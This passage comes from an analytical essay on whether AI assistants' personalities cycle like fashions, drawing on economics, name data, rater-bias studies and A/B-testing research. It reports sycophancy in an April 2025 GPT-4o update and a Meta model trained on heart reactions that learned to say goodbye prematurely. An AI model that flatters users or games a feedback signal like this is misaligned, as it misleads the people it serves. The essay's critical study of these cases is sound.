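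Coelho and colleagues object that the model bears little resemblance to real clothing. People in it can't choose their companions, and they are glad to meet others in the same outfit, which might be embarrassing at a real party. The critics also note that Pesendorfer left out Simmel's words about a desire for change when quoting him. *Response to "Fashion Cycles in Economics"*, Pesendorfer's reply, restates the argument that demand is cyclical because people use fashion as a signal. The objections make the model a poor description of how people dress, but it still shows that a company can profit from replacing a design with one that is no better, even when nobody has tired of the old one.

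### Fixed tastes and copied tastes

In 1990, Edi Karni and David Schmeidler published a model in which people's tastes stay fixed but what they buy keeps changing. The model has two social groups, and members of both value the products the higher group uses and avoid those the lower group uses. Suppose most of the higher group wears red this year and blue next year. Someone who wants to dress like that group will buy red and then blue. Shops will record a change of taste, although the person followed the same rule both years.

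Preference data could mislead a developer in the same way. If people came to associate warm replies with cheap chatbots, they might start choosing cooler replies without any change in their taste in conversation.

*The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) models tastes that change as well, because people copy each other's preferences in addition to each other's behaviour. When a new kind of hat appears, for example, some people wear it and like it, some wear it without liking it, some like it but don't wear it, and the rest neither wear it nor like it. When two people meet, one may copy whether the other wears the hat, whether the other likes it, or both. People who like the hat are quicker to copy someone who wears it. People who wear it without liking it are quicker to give it up when they meet someone who neither wears it nor likes it.

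The hat becomes more popular as long as

a × L × H > b × W × N

where L is the share of people who like the hat but don't have one, H is the share who wear it, W is the share who wear it without liking it, and N is the share who do neither. The numbers a and b measure how much liking speeds up adoption and how much its absence speeds up abandonment.

Suppose a and b are equal. Early on, L might be 0.6, H 0.05, W 0.02 and N 0.35. The left side is then 0.03a and the right side 0.007b, so the hat spreads. Later, L might be 0.05, H 0.6, W 0.4 and N 0.35. The left side is still 0.03a, but the right side has grown to 0.14b, so the hat starts to go out of fashion.

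Liking for the hat fades because enthusiasts readily copy people who wear it. Some wearers don't care about the hat, and enthusiasts may pick up their indifference. Indifferent people copy others less, so they stay indifferent and keep passing that on. Liking therefore declines while the hat is still spreading.

In this simple version, liking can only fall. In a second version with many traits, it can also rise, because a preference spreads if it happens to belong to people whom others often copy. On average, preferences for a trait rose and fell about a fifth of the trait's lifetime before its popularity did. Some traits went through several cycles, either by chance or because influential people took them up again.

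Acerbi and colleagues compared three simulations with records of American first names and 154 dog breeds. Most names and breeds stay rare while a few become very common, and those that rise quickly also tend to fall quickly. Random copying reproduced the first pattern, and a model based on social status reproduced the second. Only the model in which people copied each other's preferences reproduced both. The status model couldn't produce lasting favourites such as Mary and John, because high-status people abandoned a trait as soon as it became common. The researchers accept that a more elaborate status model might do better.

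Unlike these models, the one in *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (2010) includes boredom. In it, people get bored with an item as they keep using it, and this boredom drives the cycles. That is close to the mechanism proposed for assistants. The paper leaves for future work the possibility that consuming similar items also causes boredom.

Research on dresses also points to something like a taste for novelty. texfash's *From Miniskirts to Midi Lengths Fashion Keeps Returning Every Two Decades* reports on measurements covering more than a century. Daniel Abrams, one of the researchers, attributes the cycle to a "constant push to be different from the recent past". That push could come from boredom, but also from a wish to look different from people still wearing last year's clothes.

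Avoiding the styles of the recent past produces a cycle most easily when there are only two directions to go. A hem can't keep rising, so designers who want a change must eventually lower it. An assistant's manner can vary in many more ways. A developer who wanted to change a warm personality could make it drier, more formal or more curious, and might never return to the original. The range of dress lengths has also widened in recent years, with very short, midi and floor-length dresses all available at once. If people can choose among many styles, each person can change styles without the whole market moving together.

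### Testing the theories on first names

First names are useful for testing theories of fashion because they cost nothing and no company advertises them. Parents also choose each child's name only once, so they can't have tired of it by using it themselves, though they may have heard it too often from other families.

Berger and Le Mens (2009) analysed more than 100 years of names in France and the United States in *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes*. Names that had caught on quickly also disappeared faster. Expectant parents were more hesitant about names that had recently risen sharply in popularity, because they viewed fads negatively. These parents were rejecting names they had never used, because of how the names might later make them or their child look.

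Names that become popular quickly also tend to fall quickly, which on its own is weak evidence that a reputation as a fad can put people off. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) reproduced this pattern without any assumption about fads, by treating names like an infection that spreads with a delay and leaves a memory. The parents' own hesitation is better evidence.

Yoganarasimhan (2017), in *Identifying the Presence and Cause of Fashion Cycles in Data*, set out to distinguish cycles from random movement and identify their cause, using the names of babies born in the United States from 1940 to 2009. A name went through a cycle if its popularity rose and then fell, or fell and then rose, by a minimum amount over at least ten years. Of the 361 names that had ever been in the top 50 for their sex, more than 80% went through at least one cycle and about 30% went through two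 or more.

Popularity also had momentum. On average, about 47% of one year's change carried over into the next:

expected change this year = 0.47 × last year's change

If 1,000 more babies received a name last year than the year before, the best guess is that the name will gain another 470 this year. If popularity followed a random walk, the best guess would be no change. This momentum produces long rises and falls, but these don't come at regular intervals. The gap between two cycles of the same name was typically three to eight years, but it was 29 years or more for a quarter of the top-100 boys' names that had cycled more than once.

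To find the cause, Yoganarasimhan compared states by income and by the share of adults with a bachelor's degree. States with a larger share of graduates adopted and abandoned names earlier. Heather, for example, rose and fell in Massachusetts, Connecticut and Colorado before it did in West Virginia, Arkansas and Mississippi. Wealthier states showed no such lead. This suggests that parents used names more to seem cultured than to seem rich.

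Yoganarasimhan found that a name's popularity in highly educated states encouraged parents in other states to adopt it, while popularity in less educated states discouraged them, even after accounting for how common the name was overall. Educated parents might have adopted names first because they like novelty more, but if parents only wanted something new, it shouldn't matter who else was using the name. The finding is the best evidence from names that distinction has an effect of its own, beyond any taste for novelty.

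However, the comparison is between states, so it can't show which parents within a state were copying or avoiding others. The tests of causes also used only names that had been in the top 100. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* shows that the choice of examples can distort such results, because researchers who look only at things that rose and then fell will overestimate how much people respond to changes in popularity.

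### Do assistants meet the conditions?

Models that explain fashion cycles by a desire for distinction assume that people can see what others use and can choose differently. Pesendorfer's cycle also requires that the price fall as a design spreads and that the new design be no better than the old one. Assistants meet few of these conditions.

Most people talk to an assistant alone, so hardly anyone knows whether a colleague's chatbot is chatty or terse, whereas even strangers can see someone's coat. Some users post screenshots, and people may judge each other by which company's assistant they use. Those judgments would give a company a reason to protect its brand, but it could do that without changing the assistant's tone.

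A developer also gives the same default personality to all its users at roughly the same time, so nobody can stand out by having it and there are no fashionable early adopters to follow. The nearest exception is GPT-4o, which only paying subscribers could use after August 2025. This made an old personality exclusive, whereas in Pesendorfer's model the new design is the exclusive one. But campaigners for keeping GPT-4o mainly cited trust, its style and the lack of a good substitute, none of which depends on exclusivity.

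A fashion designer sells a coat once, so when the keenest customers have bought it, the designer has to cut the price to attract others or make a new coat. Subscriptions remove this fall in price, because subscribers pay every month for whatever model is current. Many other users pay nothing. A developer therefore has no reason to discount an ageing personality, or to replace it so that it can charge the launch price again. A new release may still win subscribers, but it has to attract them with something other than exclusivity.

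A developer can change an assistant's tone by editing the system prompt, which costs very little. In Pesendorfer's model, fashions change often when new designs cost little. If developers were selling distinction, they would have a reason to change the tone far more often than they release new models.

New personalities also tend to come with new abilities. In the fashion model, people buy the latest design only to be seen with it, because it has no other use. People who switch to a new assistant may want better code or fewer mistakes, and may just put up with the new personality. A successful launch is therefore poor evidence that users wanted a different personality.

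The model of copied preferences fits assistants better because it requires only that people pick up likes and dislikes from each other, without any need for status, prices or visible ownership. Someone who never minded an assistant's cheerful opening line may start to hate it after seeing a dozen jokes about it online. Dislike could then spread much faster than boredom would, and reach people who rarely use the assistant. But users can't copy the default personality from one another. They can share instructions for a different style, which change the assistant only for those who use them. For the default personality to cycle, the developer would also have to follow users' changing opinions, and a new preference for the old manner would have to spread later.

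There could also be a fashion among developers. There are few of them, they can all try each other's assistants, and each has reasons both to copy a popular rival and to look different from it, which are Simmel's two wishes. If so, a trait should appear at one company first, spread to the others, and then disappear from the company that started it. Users' boredom would instead make each company's assistant change according to how long its own users had used it.

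### The words that give a chatbot away

An assistant's manner becomes visible when people publish what it writes. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) searched 14 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had suddenly become more common. Certain style words became abruptly more common after large language models appeared. The change was larger than the one the Covid pandemic had caused, even though the pandemic gave medical researchers a new subject to write about.

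*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found the same rise in several research databases. In science and engineering, use of words associated with AI often grew by more than 3,000%. Papers that contained one such word also became much more likely to contain others. This may be because the words came from the same chatbot, though people can also pick up vocabulary from one another.

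Some of these words then went out of fashion. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in nearly 1.3 million scientific abstracts posted between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024. In March and April, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overused, and several of the best-known ones, including "intricate" and "pivotal", became less common from April. But the use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which it tends to avoid, continued to decline.

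This looks a lot like Simmel's account. An unusual word such as "delve" may once have suggested a careful or well-read author. Chatbots let anyone use it without effort, and it came to suggest that the author hadn't written the text. Writers who cared about their reputation then had a reason to drop it. The drop in the effort needed to produce polished prose is a rough equivalent of the falling price in Pesendorfer's model.

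Simmel called deliberate avoidance of a fashion a kind of imitation in reverse, because the fashion still determines what the person does. For example, an author who has used "delve" for 20 years and now deletes it has changed their vocabulary because of ChatGPT.

### Stigma or boredom?

Writers may have dropped "delve" because it was embarrassing, because they were sick of it, or because a new model had stopped producing it. An earlier analysis had attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline began in April, soon after the lists appeared, and that a new model would have taken longer to have an effect. They conclude that the words had probably gained a bad reputation. The timing is evidence against GPT-4o as the original cause, but weaker evidence against changes to ChatGPT in general, since OpenAI can alter how it writes between major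 releases.

The difference between rare and common words also suggests stigma. Readers come across "significant" far more often than "delve", so if repetition alone put writers off, its use should have fallen more. But "significant" is so ordinary that using it doesn't reveal that a writer used AI. Publicity may have mattered too. When Geng and Trotta checked, the two papers that had listed words such as "intricate" and "pivotal" had 87 and 58 citations, while their own paper, which had listed "significant", had 11. Citations are a crude measure of publicity, since most people who heard about "delve" probably heard about it online.

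Boredom could still play a part, because people tire most of things that stand out, and "delve" stands out more than "significant" does. But boredom should build gradually and at different times for different people, so it doesn't explain well why the best-known words began to decline together within weeks of being named. Publicity could also have made people notice a repetition they had been ignoring, and then stigma and boredom would have started at the same time.

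People abandon things to avoid looking like members of the wrong group. In a field study, Berger and Heath (2008) found that students stopped wearing a wristband when members of a "geeky" dormitory next door started wearing it. Writers who cut "delve" seem to have had a similar motive. They didn't want to look like chatbot users, though many of them probably used chatbots themselves.

Writers can keep using a phrase that irritates readers, as they have with "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared research papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026 in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Between those years, the phrase rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, or from about one to about seven in a 7,000-word paper. "Instead of", which means much the same thing, became less common.

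Two of the researchers then read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. If they had simply been tired of the phrase, the older uses should have annoyed them too. The annoying uses tended to make the rejected alternative look worse, often by dismissing a position that no competent researcher would hold. This suggests that much of the irritation came from what writers were using the phrase to do.

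This evidence is limited, because the two readers expected the newer uses to annoy them more, and the subject matter may sometimes have revealed a paper's age. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, although about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed each of them. One reader said the task seemed to make them notice certain uses more. Repetition may therefore make people more sensitive to a bad habit, which is different from making them tired of a good one.

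Authors who posted revised versions of their 2026 papers didn't remove "rather than", which was on average slightly more common in the latest version than in the first. The phrase may be too ordinary to embarrass anyone, like "significant", even though some readers now list it among the signs of AI writing. The comparison covers only the first nine months of 2026, so a later decline is possible.

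Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that people and AI judges who rate pairs of responses tend to favour those that contain the phrase "rather than". Using it once can make an answer seem careful, and a rater who sees a single response doesn't see the repetition that would make it annoying. The researchers suspect that training on such ratings spread the habit, though they couldn't inspect the data behind the commercial models.

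So far, these verbal habits have replaced one another without returning. When the researchers had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, GPT-4o used "rather than" slightly less often than the original authors, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used it about 15 to 18 times as often. Readers who had learned to spot AI writing by "delve" had to learn a different sign two years later. If developers keep removing notorious habits and training keeps producing new ones, an assistant's writing will keep changing even if nobody wants novelty. Nothing in this process requires old words to return, though one could once people forgot it was a sign of AI writing.

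Writers can also hide the signs without the developer's help. Geng and Trotta told a small OpenAI model to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The model used those words much less but didn't avoid them completely.

The same kind of instruction could help distinguish embarrassment from boredom. People who are embarrassed by a word would probably ask the assistant to avoid it only in text they plan to publish, while people who are bored with it would probably want it gone from private conversations too.

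## How do users' first impressions shape a model's defaults?

Developers learn what users like mainly from people's reactions to a single reply or to their first days with a new version. These reactions make a personality look better than it is if its appeal fades with use, as the appeal of warmth did in the UK trial, and worse than it is if people grow to like it slowly. The default could therefore drift even if no user wanted something new.

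### How reactions reach a developer

| Route | What the developer learns | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons | Which of two replies someone prefers | One reply or a short conversation |
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | Whether someone marked a reply as good or bad | One reply |
| Public leaderboards | Which of two anonymous models voters prefer | A short conversation per vote |
| A/B tests | How random groups rate and use two versions | Usually days to weeks, sometimes months |
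| Complaints | What the most vocal users dislike | Mostly the first days, though campaigns can last months |
| Cancellations and falling use | How many people leave or visit less | Weeks to months |

Most of these routes record reactions over too short a time to capture boredom. A reward model trained on paired comparisons gives a joke the same score whether it is the user's first of that kind or their hundredth. Boredom from using assistants elsewhere could still affect the data, since someone who has seen ChatGPT use emojis for a year may vote against them when comparing two anonymous replies. Developers could check for this by showing the same pairs of replies to new raters every year and comparing each year's choices.

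Cancellations and falling use cover a long enough period, but they don't show why people cancel or use a model less. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, two months after the launch of GPT-5. He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Usage figures can therefore put pressure on a company to change a model's personality. But he also wrote about unprecedented competition, and a usage figure can't show whether people were bored, found the model cold or preferred a rival.

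### What raters favour

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a paper they revised in 2026, built a tool that works out which traits people's choices reward. It starts with pairs of replies to the same prompt and a record of which reply a person chose. An AI model then judges which reply in each pair shows more of a given trait, such as politeness, or whether the trait doesn't separate them. The standard list has 40 traits. For each one, the tool calculates

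strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one reply shows more of the trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far people's choices agree with the trait beyond chance. Here it equals (p − 0.5) / 0.5, where p is the share of those pairs in which people chose the reply with more of the trait. If one reply is clearly wordier in 80% of pairs, and people choose the wordier one in 60% of those, then relevance is 0.8 and κ is 0.2. The strength is their product, 0.16. A strength of 1 would mean that one reply showed more of the trait in every pair and people always chose it, and −1 that they always chose the other.

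Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, with votes from June to August 2024. On the site, later called LMArena, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer.

| Most favoured | Strength | Least favoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
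| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

These preferences are mild, but a developer who trains on thousands of such choices will still push the model toward long, well-formatted and confident answers. As with the phrase "rather than", a rater who sees one long answer can't tell how tiresome thirty a day would be.

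The figures show only that a trait is correlated with people's choices. For example, voters may have preferred long answers because those answers contained more useful information. The result for correctness is also less reliable than the one for length, because the AI judge agreed with human labels 95% of the time on which reply was wordier but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct.

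The preference for length also depends on who is rating. In MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 rated conversations, the strength of this preference was 0.30 to 0.32 for human experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for the AI model GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing expert raters with AI ones could therefore make the bias slightly worse. In PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations centred on controversial subjects, people again favoured wordy and confident replies but also wanted more polite and less casual language, so the manner that makes a good first impression may depend on the subject.

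Leaderboards can adjust for some of this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena's ranking changed once its organisers controlled for length and formatting. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emojis and emotional tone, after noting that recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. These adjustments reduce how much style helps a model's ranking, but developers might still train on the unadjusted votes.

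### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, it entered an "experimental" version of the model on Chatbot Arena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The released version later ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports, though the differences in score between models were often small.

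Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the prompts that the experimental one had answered on the Arena, and compared the replies. The experimental version had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for both enthusiasm and engaging with the user. Since relevance can't exceed 1, a strength of 0.97 means the experimental version gave the wordier reply in at least 98% of the pairs that differed in verbosity. It was also less formal, with a strength of −0.37 for formal language.

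LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta also tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

Choosing the best of 27 variants rewards luck as well as appeal. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the top one would typically look about 20 points better than average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that this bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in. That is a good answer to the problem of luck, but the new votes also come from short conversations, so they can't correct for a manner that impresses users only at first.

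The case shows how strongly a leaderboard can reward a showy manner. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards change default personalities, because the released model had a much plainer manner.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta has also trained models directly on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but they gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

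In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no reward for them, and the third received 28% more, or about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the third.

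The third version also learned to say goodbye too often. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes tried to end conversations that had barely started. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

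Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts seemed to predict whether people would stay. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. But this compares different users of the same service. People who already like chatbots may give more hearts and also stay longer, so the comparison doesn't show that a model trained to collect hearts will keep more users. The researchers report that long-term measures such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's replies.

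Their reward model did predict hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the change in hearts during A/B tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The researchers suggest using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. But this could also block a version that users would have come to like after a few weeks.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

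On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked good on its own. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The update did well in most offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, and in a small A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users. People preferred the replies from one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

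Some of the testers whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt warned that its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery that could confirm this. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag flattery. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

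Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after completing the release, and started restoring the previous version on Monday. Sam Altman acknowledged that this version, from March, was also too flattering, but the company kept it to preserve the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. The withdrawal therefore undid only the latest of several steps towards flattery.

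Two days is too soon for users to have tired of the new manner. The complaints may not have matched the test results because an A/B test averages over everyone in it, while complaints come from the users who care most. People may also enjoy flattery more in a private answer than in a screenshot of someone else's.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum. Short-term feedback may be only part of the problem. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that affirmed their views, so a longer A/B test might have favoured the flattering model just as much. OpenAI therefore also needed to measure something other than whether people liked the model.

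### Novelty and primacy effects in online experiments

Companies that run A/B tests have long known that early results can mislead. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two common patterns in Microsoft's experiments. The novelty effect occurs when people use a feature heavily at first and then less, and the primacy effect when they use it more as they get to know it.

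In one test, Microsoft replaced a button on the MSN homepage that led to Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly each day. The researchers stopped the test early. They think people who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking because they were confused. So a novelty effect doesn't always mean people enjoyed something new. If users send an assistant more messages after its personality changes, they may be enjoying the new personality, trying it out, or repeating themselves because the assistant misunderstood them.

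Early results can also make a change look worse than it is. When another Microsoft application began showing people a special page about its latest update, views of the regular page fell by 5.1% in the first three days. By the third week the drop was 1.2%, which could have been due to chance.

To measure such changes, Sadeghi and colleagues compare how much each group has moved since the start:

change in effect = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

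T is the average for people with the new version, C is the average for people with the old one, and the subscripts mark the first period and a later period t. Subtracting the change in C removes anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. For the warm and cool versions in the UK trial, this gives −3.2 − 3.6 = −6.8 points by the twentieth session.

Analysts can then fit a curve to these changes to estimate where the effect will level off. The estimate will be wrong if something else changes the difference between the groups over time, for example if people like jokes more at weekends. Comparing people by how many days they have used the new version creates a different problem, because those who have used it on the most days tend to be the keenest users.

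Experimenters often don't expect a novelty effect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm that looks for effects that shrink in the pattern typical of novelty. It found many, mostly in experiments whose owners hadn't anticipated them. Big changes that people explore in the first few days were among the most vulnerable, and a new personality would often be such a change. However, the algorithm can't distinguish novelty from other causes of the same pattern, and starting a test on a weekend can produce a very similar one.

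### How the length of a test changes the decision

Suppose a developer can make its assistant warmer, and people's ratings follow the UK trial, where the advantage of warmth falls steadily from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Suppose also that the warmer assistant loses 5 points elsewhere in every session, for example because it corrects fewer mistakes.

| What the developer looks at | Advantage of warmth | After subtracting the cost | Decision |
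|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 11 | +6 | Release |
| Average of all 20 sessions | 7.5 | +2.5 | Release |
| Average of the last five sessions | 4.7 | −0.3 | Reject |
| Twentieth session | 4 | −1 | Reject |

A one-day test favours the warmer assistant, and a month-long test would lead the developer to reject it only if they judged it by the results from the end of the month. A/B tests are usually summarised by averaging every day so far, which includes the first week, when users were excited. In the real trial, the average for the month was 7.4 points, so the developer would still have released the warmer assistant. If the advantage kept falling in a straight line, the running average wouldn't drop below 5 points until session 34, when the advantage itself would already have disappeared.

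The result at the end of the month is also close, so measuring it takes a large test. With about 2,000 people, the trial's average had a margin of error of about 2 points. To tell whether an advantage of 4 points is smaller than a drawback of 5, a developer needs a margin below 1 point, which requires more than four times as many people. That would be easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but hard for a small one.

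Whether the warmer assistant is a mistake depends on how long it stays in use. Over the first 20 sessions, users gain 20 × 2.5 = 50 points. If the advantage then stays at 4, they lose 1 point per session and are worse off overall only after session 70, or 14 weeks of weekday use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A developer that replaces its assistant's personality that often has less reason to worry about whether users will tire of each one, provided that each replacement feels new to users.

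### Why first impressions produce a trend

Suppose the developer relies on one-day tests and tries a slightly warmer version at every release. If each step has the same figures as before, every test shows a gain of 6 points, so the developer releases every version. After five releases, the measured gains add up to 30 points, but regular users are 5 points worse off. The assistant has become steadily warmer, with no sign of a cycle.

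The trend can stop by itself, but stopping doesn't reverse the changes already made. If each further step has a penalty 3 points larger than the last, the one-day gain falls from 6 to 3 and then to 0, and the developer has no reason to go on. In the UK trial, the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one, so there are limits to what impresses people even at first.

One-day tests can also keep a developer from undoing a change. Suppose the developer tests removing one step of warmth whose drawbacks amount to 5 points. If users who are used to the warmth miss it by 11 points on the first day but by only 4 in the long run, the test shows a loss of 6 points, though users would eventually be 1 point better off. In this example, the developer keeps the warmth because of the same bias that led to adding it.

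A cycle therefore needs an opposing force. Boredom could provide it if people became so tired of warmth that a cooler version pleased them from the first day. Complaints could too. Suppose warmth rises by one point per release until it reaches 7, when angry users force the developer back to 3. The scores would cycle through 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 without anyone getting bored. Slow rises followed by sudden falls would suggest that complaints caused the cycle.

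The opposing force also has to weaken once it succeeds. In this example, complaints stop after the developer cuts the warmth, and first impressions drive the changes again. If the developer instead adds a permanent check that rejects anything above 6, the scores become 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6. OpenAI did something similar when it added tests for flattery to its pre-launch reviews, which should make a repeat of April 2025 less likely.

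Some evidence suggests that models across the industry have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge rate how strongly 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 tried to build a relationship with the user. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their test model at λ = 0.28, which is cooler than the most appealing version, at 0.5. If the test is a good guide, developers could make their models warmer still before first impressions suffered. But short tests may not have caused the rise, because developers may have wanted friendlier assistants anyway. The overall trend could also hide reversals at individual companies.

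### Longer tests and held-back groups

The obvious remedy is to run longer tests, and Google's experience with advertising shows that this can change decisions. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that more ads might seem to bring in more money in a short test, but over months, people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. After measuring this, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both its users and its business.

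Their method separates the effect of what people have learned from everything else that changes over several months. One group sees the new version throughout the test. Each day, the researchers also show it to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old version. Both groups see the same version that day, so any difference between them must come from their past experience. A developer could measure boredom with an assistant in this way by comparing people who have had a new personality for two months with people who have it for only one day.

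That would confuse people, especially in the middle of a long project, because the assistant would become playful for one day and then serious again. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a simpler design, in which both groups get the same version after the test. Any remaining difference between the groups again comes from the versions they had before, but the developer can't see it until the test ends.

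Each of Google's studies took about three months, longer than the average gap between GPT-4o's updates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) also notes that long experiments delay improvements and tie up users needed for other tests. It proposes predicting lasting effects from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the research paper behind Google's account, does this for ads, using a model based on ad quality. But Hohnhold and colleagues found the effects of changes to a page's design much harder to predict, and a new personality is probably more like a new design than a change in the number of ads. A developer would need to run several long tests of personalities before it could rely on short-term measurements to predict lasting effects.

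Another remedy is to hold back a small random group of users from every change. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook does this to measure the combined long-term effect of the thousands of tests it runs. An assistant's developer could leave 1% of its users with last year's personality. If every update won its own test but the held-back group was as satisfied as everyone else a year later, the developer would know that the gains hadn't lasted.

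For a large assistant, 1% is still millions of people, who shouldn't have to go without better answers and safety fixes for an experiment. The developer would have to give them the new model with the old manner, perhaps by using a system prompt, which may not reproduce that manner exactly. The group will also get more used to the old manner, and some may be upset when the experiment ends. The subscribers who kept GPT-4o after August 2025 can't substitute for this group, because they chose to stay with the old model.

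Longer tests and held-back groups would correct for appeal that fades, but not for flattery that people continue to enjoy. To keep that flattery out, the developer has to be willing to reject a popular version. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in early phase in which users could try a model and comment on it. Those volunteers may notice problems that don't show up in ratings, but they are probably keener on novelty than most users.

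## Have default personalities moved in cycles so far?

ChatGPT's default personality has reversed direction several times since OpenAI launched GPT-5. But the record covers little more than a year, and safety incidents, accidents and overcorrection explain most of the reversals at least as well as users' boredom does.

### What OpenAI changed and why

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The source for the first change after GPT-5's launch is Fla's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses*.

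| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Launch of a new model |
| Aug 2025 | Warmer, with touches like "Good question" | Users found GPT-5 too formal |
| 3 Oct 2025 | Better at noticing distress and calming people | To support users in distress |
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1: warmer, more conversational | To be "more enjoyable to talk to" |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2: meant to keep GPT-5.1's tone | More useful for work and learning |
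| 22 Jan 2026 | More conversational | Smoother, more natural exchanges |
| 10 Feb 2026 | More measured and grounded | To suit the tone to the conversation |
| 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer caveats, less preachy | Users' feedback, including that the tone was "cringe" |
| 16 Mar 2026 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | Better tone in follow-ups |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: more direct, with fewer emojis and follow-up questions | Less clutter |
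| 28 May 2026 | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | Easier to read |
| 24 June 2026 | Less templated formatting, more restraint | Better conversations, especially about decisions and shopping |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6: more focused answers | None specific to tone |
| Aug 2026 | Users report swearing | None (not announced) |
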